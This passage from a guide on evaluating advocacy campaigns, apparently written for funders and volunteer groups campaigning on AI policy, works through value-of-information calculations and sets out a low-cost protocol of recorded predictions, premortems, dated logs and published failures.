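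The calculation also assumes that the grants caused the wins. Since a few wins account for nearly all of a portfolio's value, the funder should spend most of its evaluation budget on them. It could commission a contribution analysis of each win and of perhaps five failures drawn at random. Comparing the two would show whether the winning campaigns did anything different. The evaluator should also check whether each win lasted, because laws can be undone. Teles and Schmitt cite America's 1986 tax reform, which later governments gradually reversed.

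None of this will work if the funder waits ten years to decide what counts as a win. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to score. Funders of AI campaigns also may not have ten years to learn from, because the most important decisions may come sooner. They will have to rely more on organisers' scored predictions about the next six months, even though the steps they predict are only weakly linked to passing a law.

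### How much an evaluation is worth

An evaluation is worth paying for only if it might change what somebody does:

Value of a study = chance that it changes the decision × gain from the change

Suppose a study has a 10 per cent chance of leading a funder to move a £100,000 grant to something twice as good. The gain from moving it would equal the value of the original grant, so the study is worth at most 0.10 × £100,000 = £10,000.

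The study is worth less if it can mislead. If three in ten of those changes are mistakes that move the grant to something half as good, the study's value is 0.07 × £100,000 − 0.03 × £50,000, or £5,500.

| Decision | Chance that the study changes it | Gain if it does | Most the study is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £100,000 grant, alternative twice as good | 10% | £100,000 | £10,000 |
| £100,000 grant, alternative 20 per cent better | 10% | £20,000 | £2,000 |
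| £100,000 grant the funder will renew anyway | 0% | Any | £0 |
| £5,000 grant, alternative twice as good | 10% | £5,000 | £500 |
| £2 million from several funders, alternative twice as good | 10% | £2 million | £200,000 |

The last row is a good reason for funders to share the cost of studies and publish the results. An experiment on whether briefings change lawmakers' behaviour could be far too expensive for any one grant but still be well worth its cost to the funders of briefings as a group.

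Morariu and Brennan reported that only 25 per cent of 211 advocacy organisations had evaluated their advocacy, and 17 per cent had worked with an outside evaluator. The funders they interviewed thought those figures were very low. But small groups may have been right not to hire an evaluator, because a £5,000 grant doesn't justify a £10,000 study.

Volunteers can do the same calculation with hours as the unit. If a group spends 2,000 hours a year on campaigning, and a review has a 10 per cent chance of moving that effort to something twice as useful, the review is worth up to 200 hours of the group's time.

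### A protocol for organisers

This protocol costs far less than 200 hours. The times are rough guesses for a volunteer group running one campaign for a year.

| What to do | Time | Worth it for volunteers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write down the demand and its deadline | 1 hour | Yes |
| List the expected steps, with a probability for each | 1 hour | Yes |
| List rival explanations for success | 30 minutes | Yes |
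| Write down what would count against success | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Keep a dated log | 10 minutes a week | Yes |
| Have an outsider interview the targets | 30 to 40 hours | Only after an apparent win or before a big decision |
| Publish the results, including failures | 4 hours | Yes |

Before a march, for example, the organisers might demand that the government open a public consultation on an AI pause by 30 June 2027. They would list the steps they expect first, such as national press coverage and a question in Parliament. Rival explanations for a consultation might include another serious AI incident, pressure from other groups, or an existing government plan. Evidence against the campaign would include an official's draft of the consultation from before the march, or MPs saying that the march had made them less willing to help. The organisers should email the page to their funder or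 another outsider before they act, so that nobody can quietly revise it.

Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, an exercise that suits this stage. The team imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. The leader reads out a reason first, which makes it easier for others to voice doubts they might have kept to themselves.

The log should record who contacted whom, when, and what they asked for. Without dates, it can be unclear whether a campaign came before or after the change credited to it, as with David Miliband's undated request for a paper on the Big Ask. After each event, the organisers can add a few lines on what they expected, what happened and what they will change. Teles recommends this practice, which is routine in armies.

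Interviews with the targets cost the most. The interviewer needs to be someone the targets can be frank with, so a friend from another AI campaign is a poor choice. A researcher or an organiser from an unrelated cause might do five interviews for a modest fee. A group with paid staff could also approach lawmakers in random order, but most volunteer groups have too few meetings to learn much from that.

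Publishing failures takes an afternoon, but a group that does it could lose its next grant. Funders have to remove that risk by promising not to punish honestly reported failures, and by asking harder questions of groups that report none. The group can wait six months before publishing and leave out the names of MPs who spoke to it in confidence.

A group with only one free hour should use it to write down its demand and the evidence that would count against success, because doing so honestly will be hard once the result is known.
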